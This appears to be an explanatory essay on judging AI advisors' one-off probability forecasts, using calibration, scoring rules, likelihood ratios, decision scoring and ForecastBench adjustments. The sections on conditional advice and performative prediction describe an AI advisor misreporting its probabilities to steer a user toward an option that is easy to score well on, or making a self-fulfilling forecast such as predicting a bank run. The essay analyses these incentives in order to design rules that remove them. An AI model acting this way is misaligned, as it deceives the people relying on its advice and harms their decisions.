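# Holding AI advisors accountable for one-off probability claims

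## Probability claims about events that happen once

AI systems now give probabilities for events such as an election result, the signing of a treaty or the success of a research project, and people act on these probabilities. An AI advisor here is any AI system whose answers people use to make decisions. A one-off claim is a probability for an event that will not repeat under similar conditions. Weather forecasters are easy to hold accountable because they announce a chance of rain every day, and after a year anyone can count how often it rained on the days with a 70% forecast. Users, auditors and the developers who train AI systems cannot check a one-off claim this way, so they need other ways to judge it.

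A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty. Some philanthropists had just launched Intercept, a $500 million fund that aims to end colds and flu. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the blog's author asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The system from the start-up FutureSearch worked for five minutes, used eight dollars of credit, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone identified in forecasting tournaments as consistently among the most accurate, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one interprets an ambiguity in the question.

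FutureSearch's system also gave reasons for its forecast. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the fund's own timeline leaves little time before 2040, and healthy people may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly. The country also has no routine surveillance of colds, so even if colds did fall by half, it might be hard to show. The three forecasts agree closely, and by mid-2026 the best such systems forecast about as well as the best people. But this doesn't establish whether 7% is a good answer to this question, or what would make it one.

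### What 7% could mean

The oldest account of what a probability claim means treats the probability as a frequency. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability of an attribute is the share of cases in a reference class that have it. A reference class is the group of cases with which one compares the new one. This definition suits dice and insurance. But American respiratory infections between 2026 and 2040 will either halve or not, and in a class that contains only that case, the frequency must be 0 or 1 and cannot be 7%. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted it and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

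Karl Popper and others placed the probability in the physical situation instead. On this view, a die has a tendency of a certain strength to land on three, and the United States of 2026, with its viruses, laboratories and habits, has a weak tendency to produce a halving. Nobody can rerun 2026 to measure that tendency. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected to single-case tendencies because no one can test statements about them.

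On a third reading, the number is a degree of belief, defined by the bets a person would accept. Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket paying one unit if the event happens. At 7%, a ticket that pays a dollar costs seven cents. This definition gives people a reason to follow the laws of probability, because anyone whose prices break them would accept a set of trades that loses money whatever happens. Prices that obey those laws are called coherent. But coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who read the same 212 sources and came away with 93% could be coherent too.

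A recent proposal fits AI advisors better. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a prediction method that reduces the situation to a few features, then turns those features into a number. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they had reduced her to "woman with this mutation" and looked up how often such women get the disease. The 87% was a risk for her, but it was constructed, since other doctors might have picked other features and reached a different figure.

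In the same way, FutureSearch's software produces the 7% by selecting certain facts about viruses and funding, which a language model converts into a percentage. Nobody has to decide whether the software believes anything. The bet still explains the number's purpose, which is to guide choices. An outsider can examine the method and the cases on which it has worked.

### Two base rates for one project

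Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of success in a reference class, and then adjust it. For Intercept, the data are unusually good. In *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2020) followed vaccine programmes from first human trials to approval in at least one country. For respiratory infections, about 233 of the 575 programmes with a company involved won approval (40.5%), compared with about 17 of the 148 without one (11.5%).

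Intercept could reasonably be put in either class, industry-sponsored or not, because its *Ending respiratory infections* describes a philanthropic fund that makes grants and also buys stakes in companies. Intercept also hopes that drug companies will step in after successful mid-stage trials, and Lo and colleagues count a programme as industry-sponsored if a company takes part at any stage. A university project can therefore end up in the more successful class because it went well. If the product turns out to be an antiviral drug and not a vaccine, the two rates drop to 16.4% and 7.7%.

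Approval is also far from guaranteeing a halving. Intercept's target is a product that prevents more than 75% of symptomatic infections and that about 60% of people take. At 75% and 60%, the direct effect is a 45% reduction, so reduced transmission and cleaner indoor air would have to supply the rest. If, purely for illustration, an approved product had a one in five chance of leading to a halving by 2040, the first vaccine base rate would give a probability of 8.1% and the second 2.3%. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by a factor of three and a half.

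Starting from the outcome makes things worse, because it can give a base rate of 100% or one near zero. The CDC's *Comparison of 20th Century Annual Morbidity and Current Morbidity* lists ten diseases in the United States, and by 2025 every one had fallen by at least 86% from its typical twentieth-century level. The base rate for "falls by half" in this list is therefore 100%, but the list includes only diseases with a vaccine. The record for colds suggests a base rate near zero. *Global, regional, and national burden of upper respiratory infections and otitis media* reports that upper respiratory infections worldwide rose from 9.68 billion episodes in 1990 to 12.8 billion in 2021. World population grew faster, so the rate per person fell, but only by around a tenth.

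This is the reference class problem, and it remains even if the probability is treated as a belief. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect the subjective interpretation along with most of the others, since a believer must also decide what kind of event this is. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should count for a particular patient. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* defends statistical tools as a way to reduce the problem across many predictions made together, but concedes that they cannot solve it for a single prediction.

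### Whether such numbers are worth having

Some critics conclude that one-off probability claims have no content. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues against estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which run from 0 to 99%. Its test for a useful probability is whether events can correct it. If someone gives a catastrophe a 30% chance, neither a good nor a bad outcome refutes the claim, because the claim allows for both. The essay also borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. It argues that a precise percentage makes uncertainty look like risk. Institutions can still make decisions without such estimates, it argues, by funding a portfolio of approaches, preferring steps they can reverse and demanding milestones before they spend more.

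This problem affects the colds question less than the extinction question, because people will be around in 2040 to check the outcome. But the first argument applies equally to both, because neither a halving nor its absence would refute the 7% estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies that avoiding numbers is worse. An expert who can't say "5%" has to say "unlikely", which could also mean 25%, and a space agency might plan quite differently for those two probabilities. Experts who give a number also aren't claiming to know more than they do. The probability of heads should be put at 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin with an unknown bias, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

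In an example from Höltgen, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If p is the chance of rain, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%. "Rain is unlikely" could mean 10% or 30%, and carrying the umbrella is the better choice only at 30%.

The defence relies on forecasters whose 17% claims come true about 17% of the time. Cosmos Institute grants that such people exist and that their numbers are useful on ordinary questions, but denies that skill at forecasting elections and ceasefires is evidence of skill at forecasting an event without precedent. That is partly an empirical matter, and a project to end the common cold is an intermediate case. The project as a whole is unusual, but it depends on clinical trials and consumer habits, which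 have plenty of precedent. The critics have a better case on precision. Astral Codex Ten cites studies in which the extra digit in a superforecaster's 23% was informative, but those studies pooled many questions, so it would be rash to read anything into the gap between 7% and 8.8% here.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about seven of a hundred claims at 7% should come true. In Höltgen's more general version, the probabilities in any set of claims should add up to the number of events that happened. Calibration is thus always relative to a set, and it is not enough on its own. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated over the year, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

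An individual claim can be scored once its question resolves, meaning that someone has settled the outcome by criteria stated beforehand. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A lower score is better in both cases.

| Score and claim | If infections halve | If they do not |
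|---|---|---|
| Brier, 7% | 0.865 | 0.005 |
| Brier, 8.8% | 0.832 | 0.008 |
| Log, 7% | 2.66 | 0.073 |
| Log, 8.8% | 2.43 | 0.092 |

The Brier score and the log score diverge for extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the log score is infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Say the forecaster believes the event has probability q but reports p. By its own lights it will score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so it expects

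q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. For an AI advisor, "belief" can mean the probability it reaches from its evidence before any other incentive changes the figure it reports.

A small change can make a scoring rule improper. If the rule uses the plain distance between claim and outcome instead of the squared error, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has an expected score of q + p(1 − 2q). For any belief below 50% this shrinks as p shrinks, so a forecaster who believes 7% does best to report 0. Even under the Brier score, the penalty for small lies is very light. With a belief of 7%, reporting 9% adds 0.0004 to the expected score, while reporting 30% adds 0.053. The proof also concerns only honesty, so a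 forecaster with a foolish belief minimises its expected score by reporting that belief.

### Why no calibration set exists here

Checking the 7% by counting would require a calibration set, which is a collection of similar resolved cases, but hardly any such cases exist. Intercept notes that few people tried to develop broad preventatives before 2020, and that many of the pandemic-era attempts stalled when funding ran out. Widening the set to "ambitious health projects" would supply more cases but bring back the reference class problem.

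Checking such claims also takes many similar cases. If the right figure for such projects were 8.8% and an advisor kept saying 7%, it would take about 800 cases before the shortfall reached two standard errors. Larger errors can be detected with fewer cases. Höltgen derives a bound under which a method whose claims are too high or too low by 20 percentage points on average would look accurate to within 5 points in at most about 10% of random samples of 200 cases, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. For a goal such as ending the common cold, there are not 200 attempts to check.

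An auditor who started collecting fourteen-year forecasts in July 2026 would also have to wait until 2040 to grade the first ones, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times. Even then, the question might not resolve cleanly, because surveillance of colds is poor and the pandemic distorted the baseline.

### What users, auditors and training each need

A user has one decision to make, and soon. A donor might be willing to support Intercept if a halving were at least 3% likely. This donor needs to know whether a careful look at the evidence could push the figure below 3%, so the gap between the two systems' estimates of 7% and 8.8% is irrelevant. With a threshold of 8%, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The donor also has to check that the number is about the right event. A fund that cut colds by a quarter would fall short of a halving but might still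 be a good use of money. FutureSearch's system did suggest asking about a 25% reduction by 2035 as a follow-up.

An auditor can assess whether the method behind the 7% gives reliable numbers across many claims without having any view about colds. This requires a dated record with the exact wording of each question, including claims that reflect badly on the company. Unlike the donor, the auditor can pool questions and wait months for some of them to resolve.

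Training is the most restrictive case because it adjusts a model after each batch of answers according to an automatic reward, so every answer needs a grade within hours or days. An outcome in 2040 comes far too late. Developers must therefore reward the model on questions with known answers, or on some substitute for the outcome, and hope that the habits it learns carry over to questions like the one about colds. The effects of any flaw in the reward carry over too. For example, a model that learned to minimise plain distance would answer 0% whenever its evidence pointed to a probability below one half, and it would do the same on the question about colds.

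## What a single outcome shows about a probability

If the surveillance data are good enough, the question about colds will resolve in 2040. The outcome can show how well 7% did against another forecast, but not whether 7% was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio compares the two forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it.

Suppose one advisor gives a planned merger a 5% chance of falling through and a rival gives it 20%. If the merger falls through, the evidence favours the rival by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1. If it goes ahead, the evidence favours the first advisor by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, because the advisors had given that outcome 95% and 80%. The user then multiplies this ratio by their earlier odds on which advisor had the better figure. If they had thought the first advisor three times as likely to have it, they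 would slightly favour the rival, by 4 to 3, after the merger fell through.

| Claims compared | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 4 to 1 for 20% | 1.19 to 1 for 5% |
| 7% and 8.8% | 1.26 to 1 for 8.8% | 1.02 to 1 for 7% |
| 1% and 2% | 2 to 1 for 2% | 1.01 to 1 for 1% |
| 0.001% and 1% | 1,000 to 1 for 1% | 1.01 to 1 for 0.001% |

There is also a limit to how strongly one outcome can count against a claim. The strongest case against it comes from comparison with a rival claim that gave the actual outcome a probability of 100%. That is 14 times the probability the 7% claim gave if colds halve, and 1.08 times if they don't. So Cosmos Institute is right that neither outcome would refute the claim, but a halving would still be fairly strong evidence against it. We would learn almost nothing from the expected outcome, no halving.

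Small risks are particularly hard to tell apart. If one advisor puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant at 1% and another puts it at 2%, each year without an accident multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102. Starting from even odds, it takes about 295 such years in a row to reach 20 to 1. A single accident cancels the evidence from about 68 of those years. Even if 1% is exactly right, the chance of going 295 years without an accident is only 5%. With accidents in 1% of years, the evidence would take about 960 years to reach 20 to 1 at its average rate.

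### The Space Shuttle

Extreme claims are much easier to test, because one or two events can discredit them. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a wide range of estimates for the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the 1986 Challenger disaster. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the high figures coming from working engineers and the low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

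NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The likelihood ratio between the two estimates is

(0.01 / 0.00001)² × (0.99 / 0.99999)¹³³ ≈ 1,000,000 × 0.263 ≈ 263,000.

The record thus favours the engineers' estimate by about 260,000 to 1. This calculation treats the risk as constant, although NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after Challenger. Feynman also gathered his estimates during the inquiry, when the engineers may have had the accident in mind. But even without the first 25 flights, which include the Challenger accident, the one loss in the remaining 110 flights favours the engineers' estimate by about 335 to 1.

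If NASA had never lost a Shuttle, the same 135 flights would have favoured management's estimate by less than 4 to 1. The actual record is strong evidence that management was wrong, but it is weak evidence about the exact risk, since it favours 2% over 1% by only 1.04 to 1. The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, Feynman reports estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant.

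There were reasons to doubt the low figure before the disaster. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets. Feynman argued that a risk of 1 in 100 should also produce near failures, and it had. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which the designers had not expected. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed, and called this a safety factor of three. Because the flights had returned safely, they discounted the danger that the erosion had revealed.

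### The wrong side of maybe

Before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning, the New York Times's model gave him 15%, and the Huffington Post's gave him about 2%. After Trump won, many people said that all the forecasters had been wrong. They made the mistake of judging a forecast only by which side of 50% it falls on. Brogan (2022), in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More*, credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with identifying this mistake.

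Trump's victory favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over the New York Times's by a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to 1, and over the Huffington Post's by about 14 to 1. It favours a 50% forecast over FiveThirtyEight's by only 1.7 to 1. The result is therefore little reason to reject FiveThirtyEight's 29%, but a fairly good reason to prefer it to the Huffington Post's 2%.

Judging a forecast only by which side of 50% it falls on also fails to penalize exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that Hillary Clinton has a 71% chance of winning gets the same mark for saying 98% as for saying 71%. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration would add 0.073 to the expected penalty.

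A related error is to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey that had only 20 participants. In the new study, 692 people read online about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The versions of the story differed in whether the man or his physician chose the operation and whether it succeeded or failed. Each participant read one version and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

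Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. They already knew the 8% risk, so the result told them very little about whether operating had been sensible. The gap was wider for the physician (1.81 against 0.45) than for the patient (1.76 against 0.90), which suggests that people who advise others may be judged more heavily by outcomes. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, but even the 44 who said outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

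The experiment used a single story, and no group rated the decision without hearing the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a larger effect in a different design. In that study, 46 people rated parents' decisions in four dilemmas, with both good and bad outcomes, and showed the bias in all four. Seeing both outcomes evidently did not eliminate it. Both experiments were about decisions, not probability claims, but a user who has just lost money on a 90% claim is in much the same position as someone who has read about the failed operation.

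### Advice about the path not taken

People often ask an advisor how likely an outcome is if they take a particular action. An answer covers several options, but the user takes only one, so the claims about the others are never tested. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a broadcaster that wants to know how likely each of two new shows is to reach ten million viewers. The broadcaster has one slot, so it will only learn about the show it airs.

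When an advisor's forecasts decide which option is tried, and only that option is scored, the advisor can have a reason to lie even under a proper scoring rule. The numbers in this example come from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), which adapts them from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose show X has a 50% chance of success and show Y has 25%, the advisor knows this, and the broadcaster airs whichever show gets the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, X airs and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it says 20% for X and 25% for Y, Y airs and the expected score is 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The broadcaster ends up with the worse show, and an auditor who checks the claim about Y will find that it was accurate.

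An advisor's expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the probability it states and q is the true probability. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score takes q as fixed. An advisor that can choose which question resolves can also shrink the second term by steering the user towards options with predictable results, such as a project that is certain to fail.

### Decision scoring rules

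A decision scoring rule is a score that takes account of how the user will choose. One way to build one is to choose partly at random. Chen and Kash prove that if every option always keeps some chance of selection, a score exists under which honesty about all of them is the only best policy. A simple version divides the Brier score by the probability with which the user picked the option that was tried. Say the broadcaster airs its preferred show with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and write B for the expected Brier score on each show. If X is the preferred show, the advisor expects

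0.95 × (B for X / 0.95) + 0.05 × (B for Y / 0.05) = (B for X) + (B for Y).

The selection probabilities cancel, so steering gains nothing. Calling X a 20% prospect now raises the expected total from 0.44 to 0.53.

The drawback is that the broadcaster must actually air the show that looks worse one time in twenty. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Small probabilities also require a lot of data, because a rarely chosen option gets a very large weight when it is chosen. This is a serious problem for one-off decisions. No government will sign a treaty because of a random draw, and if one did so on a one-in-twenty chance, a single score multiplied by twenty would be mostly noise.

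If the user always takes the best-looking option, no score can make honesty about every option the only best policy, because the advisor can change its figure for a rejected option without changing anything observable. But a score can still make the advisor honest about the chosen option and remove its incentive to steer the user. In one such rule, which Chen and Kash take from Othman and Sandholm, an advisor that gives the chosen option probability p scores 2p − p² if the option succeeds and −p² if it fails, where higher is better. An honest advisor's expected score is the square of the true probability, which is 0.25 if X airs and only 0.06 if Y does, so the advisor now has an incentive to get the better show aired.

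In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why such rules work. They show that when an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, every rule that never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the broadcaster's case, the advisor in effect buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share is worth 1 if the show succeeds. Owning shares gives the advisor an interest in the show's success. Each additional share costs more than the last, so the number it buys reveals how likely it thinks success is.

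This method can elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. If the user also rewards accuracy about the chance of a particular outcome, or about how widely the results might vary, the advisor has a reason to recommend predictable actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which a good action could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain result. With four possible outcomes, the ordinary quadratic score, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, gives an honest expert 0.25 for recommending the good action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution. If the user knows that the best action beats the others by at least some margin, they can add a reward for accuracy that is too small to outweigh that margin.

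A score based on shares also requires someone to put a number on how good each outcome is. This is easy for viewing figures but hard for a peace treaty, and Hudson points out that some outcomes could change what the user values or whether the user reports it honestly. The advisor may already have a stake in the decision, like a consultant hoping for more work. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts (2011)* develops scoring rules meant to keep such experts truthful.

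Hudson's own solution is to make two or more advisors compete. Each advisor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores add up to zero. An advisor gains nothing by steering the user to an easier question, because the question is easier for its rivals too. Suppose one advisor says 20% for show X, its rival honestly says 50%, and the broadcaster believes the more favourable figure for each show. The broadcaster airs X, and the dishonest advisor can expect to lose to its rival by 0.09. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on this kind of score also removed manipulation that models had learned earlier. The main proofs assume that all the advisors know the true probabilities, which no real advisor does.

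### Causal and merely conditional questions

A conditional claim can be accurate and still be bad advice. Astral Codex Ten discusses a party that wants to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be the stronger presidential candidate. An AI forecaster asked for each candidate's chance of winning if nominated might reason that the party would only nominate Ocasio-Cortez during an economic crisis, when voters would be turning against the other side anyway. It would then give her the higher figure, even if Newsom were the stronger candidate in every situation.

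Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose Newsom would win 95% of the time in a crisis and 45% of the time otherwise, and Ocasio-Cortez would win 90% and 40%. Newsom's chance is five points higher either way. But suppose also that nine out of ten Ocasio-Cortez nominations would happen in a crisis, compared with one out of ten Newsom nominations. Then the chance of victory given her nomination is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, and the chance given his is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%.

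The 85% and 50% are conditional probabilities. They describe how often the party wins in the cases where it nominates each person. The party needs a causal estimate of how likely it would be to win if it nominated that person whatever the state of the economy. An outcome tests the conditional claim directly. If the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez and wins, the 85% claim scores well, even though it would have been a poor reason to nominate her. Choosing the nominee at random would also fix this problem, because a nomination decided by a coin flip would carry no information about the economy.

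Astral Codex Ten notes that conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if some condition comes true, can't express the causal question in their rules. A user can ask an AI advisor for the causal figure, and FutureSearch added a feature for this after seeing a draft of the article. But nobody can grade the answer conclusively afterwards, so the user has to judge it by means other than the outcome.

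### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A donor who reads that Intercept has a 7% chance of halving colds might decide not to give, which would make that outcome a little less likely. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)*, a review of the subject, this can happen whenever a prediction concerns people. The more people trust an advisor, the larger the effect is likely to be.

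Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who order social distancing whenever a forecast gives a large Covid-19 wave more than a 50% chance. Suppose distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Then any forecast above 50% prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast avoids this problem, because "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" stays true whatever the policymakers do after hearing it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it mentions. But a conditional forecast has the same difficulty as conditional advice, since only one half of it can ever be checked against an outcome.

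In other cases there are several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the forecast is p, the resulting chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

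A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% equals the chance it produces. These values are the fixed points of f, and Oesterheld and colleagues use them as the standard of honesty. A forecast of 30% would not be honest, because it would produce a chance of 24.6%.

An advisor that cared only about its Brier score would give none of these three answers. It would forecast a run with 100% probability, and that forecast would itself raise the chance of a run to 94.6%. The expected score would be 0.054, the best available. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, although depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast.

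The problem extends beyond one formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the world, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from it. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the two was 0.10. For questions with two outcomes, they can design scores that keep the error as small as they like, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the same error might then be penalized vastly more near 67% than near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

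Whether a real AI advisor would learn to manipulate events this way depends on its training. A model trained on past questions gains nothing from influencing events, because its answers can't change what has already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some methods that hold outcomes fixed at each step, then repeat with new outcomes, settle on honest forecasts. If several forecasts would be accurate once made, the one the model reaches depends on where it started, not on which makes the outcome easiest to predict. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might still behave differently once it can influence outcomes and knows it. These results come from proofs and small simulations, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often deployed advisors act on it.

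Boeken and colleagues propose to stop rewarding predictability by estimating the q(1 − q) part of the Brier score and subtracting it. Their estimate needs at least two outcomes under each option that the user takes, and a one-off claim has only one. Other precautions work without repetition. Some Covid-19 forecasters kept to short horizons, over which new policies would have little time to change the numbers. An auditor could also ask for sealed forecasts and open them only after the questions resolve. A sealed forecast can't influence anyone, so its score is a cleaner test of the advisor, but it doesn't help a user who has to decide today.

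## Combining different questions into one track record

An auditor can learn little about an advisor from one outcome, and so will want to score many sealed forecasts together as a track record. The obvious method is to average the Brier scores, but that average depends on which questions the advisor answered as well as on how well it answered them.

Two invented advisors, Alder and Birch, each answer 100 questions. The true probability is 5% on every question Alder answers, and Alder always says 15%. The true probability is 40% on every question Birch answers, and Birch always says 40%. With q again as the true probability, the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), is 0.010 + 0.0475 = 0.0575 for Alder and 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Birch. Alder looks about four times as good, although it stated three times the true probability on every question and Birch stated the true probability exactly.

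The q(1 − q) part comes from the questions, and skill can't reduce it. The auditor can't subtract it, because nobody knows q. A difficulty adjustment, which corrects scores for some questions being harder than others, has to estimate q(1 − q) from other information.

### Scoring relative to a market or to peers

One option is to subtract another forecaster's score on the same questions. Suppose a prediction market priced Alder's questions at 6% and Birch's at 50%.

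| Expected Brier score | Alder's questions | Birch's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 0.0575 | 0.2400 |
| Market price | 0.0476 | 0.2500 |
| Advisor minus market | +0.0099 | −0.0100 |

Alder now does worse than the market and Birch does better, which is the right order.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a similar comparison with log scores. Its head-to-head score for two forecasters is 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, and p₁/p₂ is the likelihood ratio. An advisor that gave a merger a 5% chance of falling through, when a rival gave it 20%, loses 139 points if it falls through and gains 17 if it goes ahead. A peer score compares a forecaster with all the others on the question in the same way. Since peer scores on a question add up to zero, they show only how a forecaster did relative to the others, and a good score against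 weak bots is weaker evidence of skill than the same score against experienced people.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests an adjustment that needs no other forecaster. It compares an advisor's actual Brier score with its expected score if its own probabilities are right, which is p(1 − p) for a claim of p. This can expose overconfidence. But an advisor that says 50% every time has an expected score of 0.25 and always gets exactly 0.25, so it passes even though its forecasts are uninformative.

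### Fixed effects and item response models

Many questions have no market price. If several forecasters have answered overlapping sets of questions, an auditor can estimate difficulty from their scores with a two-way fixed effects model:

Sᵢⱼ = μ + αⱼ + γᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢⱼ is forecaster j's Brier score on question i, and μ is the overall average. The forecaster effect αⱼ is how much worse than average the forecaster is, γᵢ is how much harder than average the question is, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The auditor picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

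Comparing Alder with Birch requires a link between their questions. Suppose a third advisor, Cedar, answered both sets and averaged 0.050 on Alder's and 0.250 on Birch's. Alder is then 0.0075 worse than Cedar and Birch is 0.010 better, so Birch leads Alder by 0.0175. Without Cedar, or some longer chain of shared questions, we could not separate Birch's skill from the difficulty of its questions. The method also assumes that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If Cedar is unusually bad at hard questions, the method will overstate Birch's lead over Alder.

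Item response models, which come from educational testing, relax this assumption. A common version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the forecaster's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. "Success" could mean a Brier score below some cutoff. Consider two forecasters with abilities of 1 and 0, and a question of difficulty 0. With a discrimination of 2, their chances of success are 88% and 50%. With a discrimination of 0.2 they are 55% and 50%, so the second question says much less about who is better. According to Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, the benchmark Prophet Arena uses a model of this family to give such questions less weight.

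The extra detail requires many forecasters on every question. Forecasting scores also depend more on luck than school test scores do. When a 10% event happens, the forecasters who rightly said 10% get worse scores than those who said 40%, and if a model has little data, its estimates of the question's properties may reflect this luck.

### ForecastBench

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities built *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the main public test that uses these adjustments. All its questions are about the future, so no model can have read the answers in its training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that tests on past events can leak the answers in many ways.

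ForecastBench now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflict. One dataset question was whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different deadline between a week and ten years away.

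At first the benchmark ranked entries by raw Brier score, which worked because everyone had answered the same questions. This stopped working as new models arrived. The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, therefore introduced an adjusted score, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

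adjusted score = Sᵢⱼ − γᵢ + γ̄

where γ̄ is the average difficulty. For a market question, γᵢ is the market price's own Brier score. For a dataset question, it comes from a two-way fixed effects model. On dataset questions, other models that answered questions from both periods play Cedar's part and link GPT-4.5 to the superforecasters.

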